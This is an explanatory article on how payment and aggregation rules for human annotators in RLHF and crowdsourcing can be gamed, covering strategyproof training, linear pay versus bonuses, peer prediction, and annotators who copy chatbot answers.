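Averaging ratings gives people a reason to exaggerate. Suppose five people rate a response from 0 to 10. Four of them give it 5, and the fifth, Alice, thinks it deserves 7. An honest rating from her makes the average 5.4, but a 10 makes it 6, which is closer to what she wants.

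Comparisons can be manipulated too, because RLHF implicitly combines them much like a Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option a point for every rival it beats on each ballot. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed in 2024 that this can give annotators a reason to misreport, according to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026). Suppose three annotators rank the responses B, A, C and two rank them A, B, C. B wins by eight points to seven. If the two who prefer A falsely rank B last, B drops to six points and A wins.

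#### Rewarding accuracy with influence

Instead of paying money, Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, reward annotators with influence over later rounds of training. Each annotator reports a probability that one response is better than another, and the system takes a weighted average of the reports. It later learns which response customers preferred, and updates each annotator's weight:

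new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

The number α controls how quickly inaccurate annotators lose influence. Squared error works like the Brier score, so annotators keep the most weight on average by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who is 80% sure has an expected squared error of 0.16 if they say so and 0.20 if they claim to be certain. With five annotators and 100 weekly rounds, the recommended α is about 0.12, and the annotator who reports 80% would finish with roughly 1.6 times as much weight as the one who claims certainty.

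Hao and Duan measure the system's regret, which is its total extra error compared with relying on the most accurate annotator from the start. With simple averaging, regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so the extra error per round doesn't shrink. With their rule, regret grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of rounds, so quadrupling the rounds halves the bound on the extra error per round. Simulations with randomly generated preferences matched the theory.

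The method works only if customers later reveal the right answer, which makes each comparison a kind of delayed golden question. It also assumes that annotators want weight for its own sake and believe that customers' preferences follow the annotators' own probabilities. A person with a political aim could predict customers accurately for months, then use the accumulated weight to push the model toward that aim. Annotators who know that customers' tastes differ from their own gain weight by predicting those tastes, so the method elicits their forecasts of customers' preferences rather than their own preferences.

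#### Training that leaves nothing to gain

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that annotators care about how the finished model behaves. A training method is strategyproof if no annotator can get a model they like better by misreporting, whatever the others report. The goal is to maximize the annotators' average benefit.

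Existing methods fail this test. In an example based on one in the paper, Alice cares only about detail and Ben only about warmth. Response 1 scores 0.5 on each quality, and response 2 scores 0.75 for detail and zero for warmth. If both annotators are honest, response 1 wins because its total benefit is 1, compared with 0.75 for response 2. But Alice can pretend to dislike warmth as strongly as Ben likes it. Warmth then cancels out and response 2 wins, which raises Alice's benefit from 0.5 to 0.75 and reduces Ben's from 0.5 to zero. The paper shows that, in the worst case, one strategic annotator can make the results of one existing method almost arbitrarily bad.

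Full protection against strategic misreporting can greatly reduce the average benefit. The paper proves that with k annotators, any strategyproof method can, in the worst case, achieve no more than 1/k of the best possible average benefit. With ten annotators, the limit is a tenth, however many comparisons each of them makes. The proof relies on the paper's reading of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, which is that such a method must either obey one fixed annotator or choose between two fixed options. The other nine annotators might hate what that one likes, and both fixed options might be worthless to everyone. This limit applies to the worst case, and typical results could be much better.

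A method can do better if it leaves annotators a small incentive to lie. One such method estimates how much each annotator values each feature of a response, then takes the median for each feature. If five people's values for warmth are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 9, the median is 3. The last person can't raise it by claiming 90, although that would raise the average from 3.8 to 20. Because the estimates are uncertain, the method chooses the model that does best under the least favourable plausible medians.

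Hao and Duan reached the opposite conclusion about medians because they assumed annotators have different motives. In their model, annotators want the system to select their own report, so they all shift their reports towards a common answer that may be nobody's real preference. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that annotators want the median to be close to their true value, which exaggerating doesn't help them achieve.

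The guarantee assumes that each annotator's preferences are a weighted sum of known features and that the model can adjust every feature independently. The second assumption is hard to satisfy if, for example, more detail always means less brevity. When both hold, the most an annotator can gain by lying is roughly proportional to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of pairs each annotator compares. Quadrupling the number of pairs therefore halves the possible gain, provided the pairs cover the range of things the model might do.

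This method loses some accuracy. The bound on the lost benefit has two parts, one proportional to √(d/k) and one to k·√(d/n). The first part comes from using the median instead of the average, and it shrinks as the number of annotators grows. The second part grows with the number of annotators, so if that number doubles, each annotator must compare four times as many pairs to keep this part the same, which is eight times as many in total. The second part remains even if all the annotators want exactly the same thing.

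In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) study how to combine people's preferences, leaving aside how to estimate them from noisy comparisons. They assume that preferences are weighted sums of features. One of their strategyproof methods uses each person's preferences to cast a vote on every pair of responses the model will have to choose between, and the majority decides. Only the direction of a preference counts, so people gain nothing by exaggerating, but 51 people with a slight preference can outvote 49 with a strong one.

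Another of their methods, random dictatorship, picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences. Nobody gains by lying, since a report matters only if the person who gave it is picked. If 70% of people want short answers and 30% want detailed ones, the minority gets its way 30% of the time, but never under majority voting. The researchers prove that a single model can give everyone the same expected benefit as this lottery, so a developer wouldn't have to base the whole model on one person's preferences.

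## Turning a quality score into a payment

Most annotators probably want money more than influence, so a requester who can score their work still has to decide how much to pay for each score. One option is linear pay, a fixed amount per point, and another is a bonus for everyone who reaches a pass mark. The two can cost very different amounts for the same work, and a bonus can reward dishonesty even when the score itself doesn't.

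Both face moral hazard, since the requester can't see how careful an annotator was. Economists compare what a contract achieves with the *first-best*, which is what the requester would get if they could see effort and write it into the contract.

Suppose a batch of labels costs an annotator 10η² dollars' worth of effort, where η is the effort level. Full care then costs $10 and an effort level of 80% costs $6.40. A requester who wanted 80% and could see it would need to pay only $6.40, if the annotator had no better use for the time. In practice the requester sees how many of 100 golden questions the annotator gets right. If annotators care only about their average pay, each of these contracts makes 80% their best choice:

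| Contract | Average cost | Lowest possible payment |
|---|---|---|
| $6.40 for visible effort of 80% (first-best) | $6.40 | $6.40 |
| 32¢ per correct answer, minus a $22.40 fee | $6.40 | −$22.40 |
| 32¢ per correct answer | $28.80 | $0 |
| $10.37 for at least 85 correct answers | $9.95 | $0 |

Paying 32 cents per correct answer is expensive because someone who guesses still gets about 50 right and collects $16. The requester can recover the excess with a fee, but then anyone with fewer than 70 correct answers owes money. The bonus costs much less because guessers almost never get 85 right.

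### Why annotators drift towards the pass mark

More checks should make the bonus work better. An annotator with an effort level of 80% gets 90% of answers right on average, so with 100 golden questions they have about a 4% chance of scoring below the 85% mark. With 1,000 questions, that chance is less than one in a million. In ordinary statistical tests, the chance of a mistake falls exponentially like this as the sample grows.

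But annotators who are almost certain to pass can save themselves some work. If the bonus and the pass mark stay the same, this is what pays best:

| Golden questions | Most profitable effort level | Chance of missing the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 75% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 72% | 0.3% |

At 70% effort, an annotator's average score equals the pass mark, and annotators settle slightly above that level. *How Humans Help LLMs* explains why. Near the mark, a little more care greatly improves the chance of a bonus, but well above it, more care adds almost nothing. Plotted against effort, the gain from extra care is a bell-shaped curve around the mark. Annotators increase their effort until the gain is no longer worth the extra work, which happens where the curve is falling, slightly above the mark. With more checks, the bell narrows and that point moves closer to the mark.

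To keep annotators at 80%, a requester has to raise the pass mark towards 90% correct as the number of checks grows. Honest, careful people then miss the bonus by bad luck more often than you would expect from an ordinary test. Their chance of missing it falls only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of checks.

Liu and colleagues extend this result to a much wider class of tests. In their version, the requester estimates effort as the level that makes the observed answers most probable, and pays a bonus if the estimate is high enough. The method covers written answers with numerical grades as well as pass-or-fail checks.

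The drift depends on annotators being able to cut their effort slightly. According to *How Humans Help LLMs*, Frick and colleagues showed in 2023 that a bonus approaches the first-best exponentially fast when annotators choose from a short list of effort levels. If the only options were 0%, 40% and 80%, an annotator who dropped from 80% to 40% would almost certainly lose the bonus. A real annotator can always skim one more item, so the slower rate seems more realistic.

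### Paying for every correct answer

Under linear pay, each additional correct answer earns the annotator the same amount, whether they already have 60 or 95. Because there is no threshold to reach, annotators are still rewarded for further effort when their score is high.

*How Humans Help LLMs* compares the two contracts for risk-averse annotators. These annotators would accept somewhat lower average pay for more certainty, so the requester has to pay them extra for the risk that checks introduce. The extra is roughly proportional to the variance of their pay. The variance of an average over n checks falls as 1/n, so the gap between linear pay and the first-best also shrinks as 1/n. With a bonus, the variance depends on how often annotators miss it, and the gap shrinks only as 1/√(n log n). Going from 100 checks to 10,000 cuts the linear gap by a factor of 100 and the bonus gap by a factor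 of about 14.

The paper also proves that no contract can beat the 1/n rate. To hold annotators at 80%, the requester has to distinguish that level from 79%, and the information for telling such close levels apart grows only in proportion to the number of checks. However, these results concern long-run rates and don't show which contract is better with 20 golden questions.

Better checks help as well as more of them. With c again measuring how informative a check is, the linear gap is proportional to

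(1 − c²η²) / (c²n)

At an effort level of 80%, repeated pairs with c = 0.9 require about 1.7 times as many checks as golden questions with undisputed answers, and an expert with an alignment of 0.2 needs about 68 times as many as those golden questions. The researchers calculated the gap to the first-best for the four preference datasets whose splits they had estimated, and it shrank faster with linear pay than with a bonus. They relied on assumptions about how annotators value money and effort, and did not test the contracts on anyone.

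If annotators were not risk-averse, one golden question would be enough. In the example above, the requester could pay $9.60 for a correct answer and charge $22.40 for a wrong one. An annotator with an effort level of 80% is right nine times out of ten and so averages $6.40, the same as in the first-best. Hardly anyone would accept such a gamble, so the number of checks matters.

### When a bonus rewards lying

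An annotator can't improve their score on golden questions by giving answers they believe are wrong, so a bonus for correct answers may weaken effort but doesn't encourage lying. Peer scores can encourage lying, because most truthful mechanisms guarantee only that honesty gives the highest *average* score, and an annotator who needs to reach a pass mark may prefer a lower average with a better chance of an unusually high score.

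In the harmful-post example, payment by frequency (one divided by how common an answer is) gives 6.67 points for agreeing on "harmful" and 1.18 for agreeing on "fine". If the colleague is honest, three strategies give these results on each post:

| Strategy | Average score | Chance of at least 1.18 | Chance of 6.67 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answers | 1.29 | 82% | 6% |
| Always "harmful" | 1.00 | 15% | 15% |
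| Always "fine" | 1.00 | 85% | 0% |

Honest answers earn the highest average payment, but a rater who needs the top prize has the best chance of getting it by always answering "harmful", and one who needs any payment at all has the best chance by always answering "fine".

Adding up scores over several posts doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the requester pays a bonus for scoring at least 20 points on ten posts. An honest annotator averages 12.9 points and wins the bonus about 10% of the time. Someone who calls every post harmful averages only 10 points but wins it 18% of the time, because three matches are enough to reach 20.

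Correlated agreement has a similar weakness, because it can give honest people negative scores. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* shows this with an annotator who answers two questions, each used once for the bonus and once for the penalty. With the harmful-post probabilities, honest answers score +1 about 9.1% of the time, −1 about 1.6% of the time, and zero otherwise. Answering "fine" to everything always scores zero, so an annotator who would lose their account after a negative score is safest doing that without reading the posts.

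The paper therefore requires the stronger guarantee that the payment for whole rankings provides, which it calls stochastic-dominance truthfulness. If an annotator's colleagues are honest, being honest must give the annotator at least as good a chance of reaching any given score as any other strategy would. Honesty is then best for every annotator who prefers higher scores.

### Turning scores into lotteries

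Any truthful score with a highest and lowest possible value can meet this requirement if the requester turns it into a lottery. The requester rescales the score to run from 0 to 1 and uses it as the annotator's chance of winning a fixed prize. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* calls this direct rounding. An annotator either wins the prize or doesn't, so everyone who wants it prefers the highest chance of winning, and honesty gives the highest chance because it gives the highest average score. For a single post in the table above, an honest annotator would win 19.4% of the time and someone who always gave the same answer would win 15%.

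However, a single lottery wastes most of the information in a batch. Researchers measure this with *sensitivity*, how much the expected score changes with effort, divided by the score's standard deviation.

Suppose annotators who are right 90% of the time label 100 posts, half of them harmful. Output agreement is truthful in this case because neither answer is more common. Honest annotators agree on 82% of posts and a guesser agrees on 50%. An honest annotator's agreement rate has a standard deviation of 3.8 percentage points, so the 32-point gap gives a sensitivity of 8.3. If the requester replaces the rate with a single lottery that an honest annotator wins 82% of the time, the standard deviation rises to 38 points. Sensitivity falls tenfold to 0.83, and 18% of honest annotators get nothing.

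Partition rounding recovers some of the loss. The requester splits the items into K groups, scores each group, runs a lottery for each, and pays according to the share of lotteries the annotator wins. Honesty gives the annotator the best chance of winning each lottery and, if the groups are independent, of reaching any given number of wins. Sensitivity is √K times that of any one of these lotteries alone.

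How much this helps depends on the original score. Output agreement loses nothing, because it can treat each of the 100 posts as its own group and each post already scores 0 or 1. Correlated agreement needs two posts per score, which leaves only 50 groups, and the posts it uses for penalties provide no information about effort. Payment by frequency needs only one post per group, but rescaling to the large top prize makes most lotteries hard to win. Agreement on "fine" wins only 17.6% of the time in the example, and would win about 1% of the time if annotators called only 1% of posts harmful.

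### Enforced agreement

Under output agreement, annotators score higher by always saying "fine" than by answering honestly, because they give the common answer more often. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* introduces enforced agreement, which fixes how many times each answer can count. If an annotator gives one answer too often, the requester changes some of those answers at random before counting agreements with a colleague. The requester uses the changed answers only for scoring and can still train a model on the originals.

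For example, an annotator labels ten posts, writing 0 for "fine" and 1 for "harmful", and the requester has set a target of five of each. Seven posts look fine to the annotator and three look harmful. If they report this honestly, the requester changes two of the seven 0s to 1s. Using the probabilities from the harmful-post example, the expected number of agreements is:

| Posts | Chance of agreement on each | Expected agreements |
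|---|---|---|
| Five that look fine and still count as 0 | 89.4% | 4.47 |
| Three that look harmful and count as 1 | 40% | 1.20 |
| Two that look fine but now count as 1 | 10.6% | 0.21 |
| Total | | 5.88 |

If the annotator reports 0 for all ten posts, the requester changes five of those reports at random, and the expected number of agreements falls to 5.00. Under plain output agreement, reporting ten 0s would produce 8.06 expected agreements, compared with only 7.46 for honest reporting.

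Honesty also gives the best chance of reaching any particular number of agreements. The final answers always contain five 0s and five 1s, so a lie can change only which posts end up in each group. An honest annotator gets all three harmful-looking posts into the group of 1s. If a lie moves one of them to the 0s, a fine-looking post has to take its place among the 1s. This swap lowers the chance of agreement on one of the 0s from 89.4% to 60%, and on one of the 1s from 40% to 10.6%.

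This proof requires only that colleagues are likelier to give an answer when the annotator saw the same thing, which for two labels means that their answers are positively correlated. It works for any target. The requester doesn't need to know how common harmful posts are, but a target close to the true mix means fewer random changes and so a more sensitive score. For 100 posts from the same example, the formulas give these sensitivities at full effort:

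| Method | Does honesty give the best chance of reaching every score? | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated agreement, as originally designed | No | 2.1 |
| Correlated agreement, partition rounding | Yes | 0.5 |
| Payment by frequency, partition rounding | Yes | 1.1 |
| Enforced agreement, target of 50 harmful | Yes | 1.2 |
| Enforced agreement, target of 15 harmful | Yes | 1.9 |

With a sensitivity of 0.5, someone who reads every post scores on average only half a standard deviation above someone who reads none and labels a random 15% as harmful. Enforced agreement with a good target does nearly as well as the original version of correlated agreement, and it remains safe when the requester adds a bonus.

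#### More than two answers

With three possible answers, enforced agreement keeps its guarantee only if the chance that a colleague says "ape" is the same whether the annotator saw a monkey or a leopard. Real annotators would violate this condition because they confuse apes with monkeys far more often than with leopards. A requester who knows how likely each pair of answers is can choose the changes so that honesty still has the highest average score, but some lies may have a better chance than honesty of reaching a particular pass mark.

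For tasks with more than two labels, payment by frequency with partition rounding was the most sensitive of the safe methods the researchers tested, using the error rates of 110 people who had sorted tweets into four sentiment categories. Payments for rankings need no rounding. Chen and colleagues prove that their ranking payment keeps its guarantee even when annotators only pick the best few responses or sort responses into fixed-size tiers.

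Enforced agreement adds little for preference pairs, even though they have two possible answers. If the requester shows the two responses in random order, the one on the left wins half the time, so neither position is the more popular answer. Plain output agreement then gives honest annotators the best chance of reaching any given score, provided their judgements are positively correlated. Enforced agreement is more useful for questions where one answer is much more common, such as whether a post is abusive.

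### What a bonus saves

A more sensitive score should let the requester buy the same effort for less money. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* tests this in a simulation with 50 annotators and 500 tasks. Each annotator answered 50 tasks, so every task had five annotators. The error rates came from a dataset in which 18 people judged whether chemical compounds were suitable for synthesis. Each simulated annotator's utility was their average pay minus the cost of their effort, which rose with the square of the effort. Payments could not be negative.

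The researchers compared the cheapest linear payment for any truthful score with a bonus for annotators who scored above a threshold, set so that about a quarter would pass. Enforced agreement with a bonus required the lowest total payment, and its advantage over linear pay was larger when the requester wanted more effort. Careful answers make peer scores more precise, and that precision can reduce payments more under a bonus than under linear pay. More sensitive scores also tended to cost less.

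The researchers only simulated payments, and the simulation leaves out several things that could raise the cost. It checks that annotators can't gain by changing their effort slightly, but they might gain by making no effort. In the golden-question example, a bonus of $2.43 for 90 correct answers would pass the same check, but the average payment would be $1.42 for $6.40 worth of effort, so an annotator would do better to guess. The plotted costs also ignore whether annotators would accept the job, although the researchers separately mark the minimum payment that would persuade them to. Finally, the simulated annotators make independent errors, which seems optimistic given the clustered mistakes in CIFAR-10N.

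The requester also has to fix the threshold in advance. Paying whoever finishes in the top quarter instead creates a tournament, where stochastic dominance doesn't guarantee honesty. Annotators' scores are correlated, so a lie that lowers an annotator's own score might still improve their chance of beating the others. However, *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) cites a finding by Zhang and Schoenebeck that tournaments motivate effort at lower cost than linear pay in certain settings where payments can't be negative.

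### Choosing between linear pay and a bonus

*How Humans Help LLMs* favours linear pay and *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* favours a threshold, but these results are compatible because the papers make different assumptions about annotators. The first assumes that annotators dislike risk and that some payments can leave them worse off than if they had refused the job. The second assumes that they don't mind risk and that nobody can charge them. Most annotators probably dislike risk and would refuse to pay a fee, and neither paper covers that combination.

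The golden-question example suggests that the choice of payment scheme depends partly on what annotators could earn elsewhere. If they have no better use for the time, the requester has to pay them at least $6.40. Linear pay without a fee costs more than four times that, while the bonus costs $9.95.

Now suppose the annotator could earn $22.40 elsewhere in the same time. The requester then has to pay at least $28.80 under any contract, and linear pay of 32 cents per correct answer costs exactly that. A base payment of $18.85 plus the $10.37 bonus costs the same on average but is riskier for the annotator, whose pay has a standard deviation of about $2.03, compared with 96 cents under linear pay. Linear pay is therefore the better choice for well-paid experts. It also keeps any truthful peer score truthful.

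## Annotators who agree without doing the work

Peer payment assumes that two annotators' answers are related only because both looked carefully at the same item. This assumption is weak because annotators can also agree by basing their answers on another feature of the item, if it has one that everyone can see at a glance, and collect the same payment.

Suppose annotators grade essays as good or poor. Half of the essays are good and half are long, and length is unrelated to quality. If careful graders are right 90% of the time, their grades match 82% of the time on the same essay and 50% of the time on different essays, so a bonus-penalty payment gives them an average of 0.32 points. Graders who call every long essay good and every short one poor always agree on the same essay, and their grades also match 50% of the time on different essays. They earn an average of 0.50 points without reading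 the essays.

The penalty stops annotators from profiting by giving every item the same answer, but it doesn't help here because length varies from essay to essay, just as quality does.

Honest grading is still an equilibrium, because a grader who judges by length while everyone else reads earns nothing. Length doesn't predict what careful colleagues will say. But if a share s of colleagues judge by length, reading earns 0.32 × (1 − s) points and judging by length earns 0.50 × s. Once s passes 39%, the remaining readers would earn more by judging on length too. If reading takes effort worth 0.10 points to a grader, the threshold falls to 27%.

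### Why no peer score can rule this out

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove that the problem affects any payment rule that depends only on the reports and doesn't require the requester to know in advance how often each combination of reports should occur. Their example is students who grade one another's essays and can see length, formatting and grammatical mistakes with hardly any effort.

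The proof compares two situations. In the first, careful reading produces one pattern of agreement and judging by length produces another. In the second, the patterns are swapped. The payment rule depends only on the reports, so it pays each pattern the same amount in both situations. The better-paid pattern therefore comes from judging by length in one of the two situations, so no such rule can guarantee that careful work is the best-paid equilibrium.

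If careful reading takes effort and grading by length happens to produce the same pattern of agreement, both pay the same, so every grader is better off grading by length. This is more serious than relabelling, because one outside fact can restore the meaning of swapped labels, but grades based on length contain no information about quality.

#### Checking some essays instead

The proof no longer applies if the requester brings in outside information, such as a trusted grader who marks a random share p of the essays. On those essays, annotators earn a score for matching the trusted grader. On the rest, the requester can pay either a peer score or a fixed sum. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that paying peer scores usually requires more checks than paying a fixed sum, even though peer scores use more information.

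To see why, suppose a point is worth $1 and reading an essay takes effort worth 4 cents to a grader. Suppose also that the trusted grader is always right and the requester scores checked essays with the same bonus and penalty. A careful grader averages 40 cents on a checked essay, while one who grades by length averages zero.

If graders get a fixed sum for unchecked essays, reading pays once 0.40p exceeds 0.04, where p is the share of essays checked, so the requester has to check just over 10% of them. If a peer score sets the pay for unchecked essays instead, a group of careful graders earns 0.40p + 0.32(1 − p) − 0.04 per essay, and a group that grades by length earns 0.50(1 − p). Careful work becomes the better-paid equilibrium only when p reaches about 38%, because the checks have to make up for both the cost of reading and the extra 18 cents that graders earn on each unchecked essay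 by agreeing about length.

The fixed sum also gives a stronger guarantee, because a grader's pay doesn't depend on colleagues and reading carefully is the best choice whatever they do. With peer scores, checking 38% only makes careful work the more attractive of two equilibria. The requester would have to check 60% to make reading worthwhile for a grader whose colleagues all go by length.

The general theorem applies whenever annotators would all be paid more for agreeing on the low-effort signal than for honesty if reading took no effort and nobody checked. According to Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, this condition holds for every payment rule of this type that they knew of, including those of Dasgupta and Ghosh and of Shnayder and colleagues, if the low-effort signal is the same for everyone and each of its values is equally common. They had also used checks with a fixed reward in a large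 university class and report that the system worked well over three years.

De Alfaro and colleagues proposed a way to get careful grading from more students with the same number of trusted checks. They place students in tiers, check only the top tier against trusted grades, and compare each lower tier with the one above it. The top tier has a reason to be careful, which gives the second tier a reason too, and so on down. The guarantee holds only if every student knows which tier they are in.

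Annotation differs from a classroom in two ways. A teacher can give out grades and virtual points for free, so the theorem includes only the cost of checking, but a requester also has to count payments. And an expert's opinion is much less informative about a close preference pair than a trusted grade is about an essay, so the requester has to check more pairs or pay more for each.

### How many checks a peer score is worth

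*Spot Check Equivalence* disputes the claim that peer prediction makes things worse, mainly because the theorem holds the payments fixed. If the requester doubles the payment for a checked essay, the share that needs checking falls from 10% to 5%, and larger payments lower it further. The share of checks is therefore a poor measure of a payment's quality. This objection to the measure is fair, but in the essay example, the version with peer scores still needs checks on 34% of the essays when every payment is doubled.

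A peer score is better judged by how little the requester has to pay to motivate a given level of effort. The paper defines the score's spot check equivalence as the share of items that the requester would have to check against the truth to motivate the same effort for the same money. A value of zero means the score is useless, and a value of one means it works as well as checking every item.

The researchers estimated this in simulations with 50 annotators and 500 tasks, using error rates from a set of tweets in four categories. Each annotator's pay depended on how many colleagues they outscored. At an effort level of 60%, output agreement and payment by frequency were worth more than checking 60% of the items, and correlated agreement was worth slightly less than checking half. These figures are impressive because the checks in the comparison are never wrong.

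Peer scores were much less useful when everyone's effort was low, because colleagues' answers were then too noisy to compare with. Unlike the other two, correlated agreement improved as each annotator did more tasks, which makes it easier to estimate which answers tend to occur together.

But the simulated annotators who made no effort answered at random and independently of one another, so they had no low-effort signal in common. The results show that peer scores can replace many checks when careless annotators guess at random, which is the easier case. *Spot Check Equivalence* acknowledges that low-effort signals could be grounds for a very strong critique. For example, people might judge a language model's answers by how authoritative they sound, because that is much easier than finding out whether they are true. Paying for agreement would then reward annotators for training the model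 to sound authoritative.

To address this, Kong and Schoenebeck proposed in 2018 that careful annotators be paid for correctly predicting a hasty grader's judgement as well as for giving their own. Someone who has read an essay can usually see that a hasty grader will like it because it is long, but the hasty grader can't tell what a careful reader would conclude. The method assumes that people who make more effort know everything that people who make less effort know, and a later experiment with human participants found some evidence of such a hierarchy. Like the Bayesian truth serum, though, it requires extra predictions from annotators.

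### Do people find the lazier equilibrium?

A payment may have a profitable dishonest equilibrium that nobody discovers. In 2005, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser suggested that honesty would be the natural choice, because people can't easily communicate and many prefer to tell the truth. In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao and colleagues tested this with what they describe as the first controlled online experiment on a peer-prediction payment. They recruited more than 3,000 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk.

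The players played children on Halloween night. All the children in a group visited the same house, and each secretly received a sweet. There were two types of house, which gave out M&M's and gummy bears in different proportions, so a child who got M&M's had reason to think the others were more likely to have got them too. A clown then asked each child which sweet they had received, and paid them according to their claim and the others' claims.

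Groups of three or four played for 20 or 30 rounds. After each round, players saw a summary of the others' claims, but they couldn't send messages. Everyone received $1 for taking part and a bonus equal to their average reward per round, which ranged from 10 cents to $1.50. The analysis covered 413 of these groups and 411 people who played alone, without peer payment.

Honest reporting was an equilibrium under every payment rule, but under some rules lying paid more. Under one such rule, players who all claim the same sweet every time earn $1.50 or $1.20 a round, depending on the sweet, while honest players average 91 cents. Under rules that favoured coordination in this way, most players ended up making the same claim whatever they had received.

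Other rules for groups of four removed the incentive for everyone to make the same claim. Under one of them, players earn 15 cents when all four make the same claim, compared with an average of 50 cents for honesty. These rules stopped players from all agreeing, but didn't make them honest. Most people who played without peer payment were consistently honest, so the payment appears to have made players less honest.

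This is strong evidence that people can find a dishonest equilibrium without talking to each other, but weaker evidence about ordinary annotation. The players faced the same few people for many rounds, knew the payment table, and could watch a pattern emerge. Annotators on a large platform usually have none of this information. The instructions also made clear that misreporting was acceptable, because workers on Mechanical Turk tend to expect punishment for it.

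Honesty took the players no extra effort either, since the sweet was on their screen. The experiment therefore tested whether people would report what they already knew, not whether payment would make them look more carefully. *Trick or Treat* limits its warning to cases where honesty and strategic behaviour take about the same effort. The experiment also used a payment method from 2009 that scores one item at a time and lacks the bonus-penalty payment's protection against everyone giving the same answer.

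#### More encouraging experiments

John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) surveyed psychologists anonymously about whether they had used questionable research practices. As *Trick or Treat* reports, those whose payment depended on the Bayesian truth serum admitted to more of these practices than a control group did. Since few people would falsely confess to bad research, the difference probably reflects greater honesty. But respondents were recalling their own past, which took little effort and gave them no common signal to agree on.

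Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) come closer to annotation, with an online experiment that tested different incentives for raters, including one that used a description of the Bayesian truth serum. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown list this experiment among the studies in which people reported truthfully, while *Trick or Treat* counts it among those that used peer prediction without evaluating it. The disagreement matters because a description may change behaviour for reasons unrelated to the mathematics. Raters who learn that someone will compare their answers with other people's may take more care even if they don't understand how the comparison works.

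Both experiments took place before Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed the bonus-penalty payment in 2013. For peer scores, they and the Halloween game offer little support for the fourth premise, that annotators respond to scores by working.

### Chatbots as a shared shortcut

Annotators who copy a chatbot's answers can agree without coordinating. If they use the same chatbot, or ones trained on similar data, they will give much the same answers, including the same wrong ones. A chatbot's answer, like an essay's length, is a signal that takes little effort to obtain, but the chatbot's answer is also related to the right one.

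*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 estimate that as many as 40% of Mechanical Turk workers used language models for a text summarisation task. Because that estimate is three years old and concerns writing, a requester can't use it to determine how many annotators in 2026 consult a chatbot before choosing between two responses. Programs that look for machine-written text don't help either, because an annotator who clicks on the preferred response writes no text for them to check.

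Requesters pay annotators for information a chatbot can't supply, such as which of two responses the annotators themselves prefer. Labels copied from a chatbot are sometimes more accurate than human ones, but a requester can get them directly for much less than an annotator's wage.

#### Removing what a model already predicts

Zhang, Pang and colleagues adapt correlated agreement so that copied answers earn nothing. The requester first has a language model label the items, then groups them by its label. The mechanism then works as before, except that the penalty for agreement always comes from another item in the same group.

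Suppose half of a set of posts are harmful, careful annotators are right 90% of the time, and the model is right 80% of the time about both kinds of post. Some annotators copy the same labels that the requester has. If people's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, these are the average scores:

| Annotator and colleague | Ordinary bonus-penalty payment | Penalty from the same group |
|---|---|---|
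| Both careful | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| One careful, one copies the model | 0.24 | 0 |
| Both copy the model | 0.50 | 0 |

Under the ordinary payment, copying the model's label earns three quarters of the honest score when the colleague is careful, and more than the honest score when the colleague also copies. When posts are grouped by the model's label, a copier gives the same answer to every post in a group. The copier is then just as likely to agree with a colleague on different posts as on the same one, and so earns no points. Careful annotators still earn points because they can tell which of the posts the model calls harmful are actually harmful.

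This is the same remedy as drawing bonus and penalty posts from one forum, and it also works for the essays. If the penalty for a long essay always comes from another long essay, graders who go by length score zero and careful graders keep their 0.32 points. The requester has to guess which shortcut people are taking, and that guess adds outside information, so the remedy doesn't contradict the impossibility proof.

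An honest annotator who happens to agree with the model on every item also scores zero. That is reasonable if the score measures what a person adds to the model, but hard to defend if it measures how carefully they worked. Researchers have not yet worked out how such a score should treat someone who consults a chatbot and then makes their own judgment.

#### How well the assumptions hold

The most general guarantee covers every way of combining one's own judgement with a chatbot's answer. It requires that, after accounting for the label from the requester's own model, a copied answer contains almost no further information about the truth or about other copied answers. The researchers tested this condition with five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and found that it generally fails. Two answers from the same model to the same question usually remain related even after accounting for that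 label.

A weaker condition is enough to handle simple cheating, in which annotators answer some items honestly and copy or guess the rest. Within the groups, two people's answers must be more closely related to each other than a person's answer is to a chatbot's, or than two chatbots' answers are to each other. This generally held when the requester used the same model as the cheating annotators.

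The grouping mattered a lot for preference comparisons. In a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between two responses, GPT-4's choices were at first more closely related to people's choices than two experts' choices were to each other. An ordinary peer score could therefore pay someone who copied GPT-4 more than it paid an expert. Taking a separate set of GPT-4 answers into account reversed the order.

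If the requester doesn't know which model to use, Zhang, Pang and colleagues suggest calculating a score for each likely model and keeping the lowest score. The model may not need to label every question. In nearly all of their tests, having it label half of the questions was enough to beat ordinary correlated agreement.

#### A test with simulated cheats

The researchers then replaced some of the real annotators with simulated cheats. Up to 20% of the crowd copied a chatbot, up to 20% answered at random, and up to 20% nearly always gave the most common answer. Besides the preference comparisons, they used 3,459 social media comments, each labelled by five people for hatefulness, offensiveness and toxicity. The table shows how often a real annotator outscored a cheat when the copied answers came from GPT-4. An uninformative score would rank the real annotator higher half the time.

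| Task | Correlated agreement | Dawid–Skene model | Correlated agreement within groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hatefulness | 84% | 81% | 85% |
| Offensiveness | 92% | 89% | 94% |
| Toxicity | 89% | 85% | 91% |
| Preferences | 70% | 68% | 85% |

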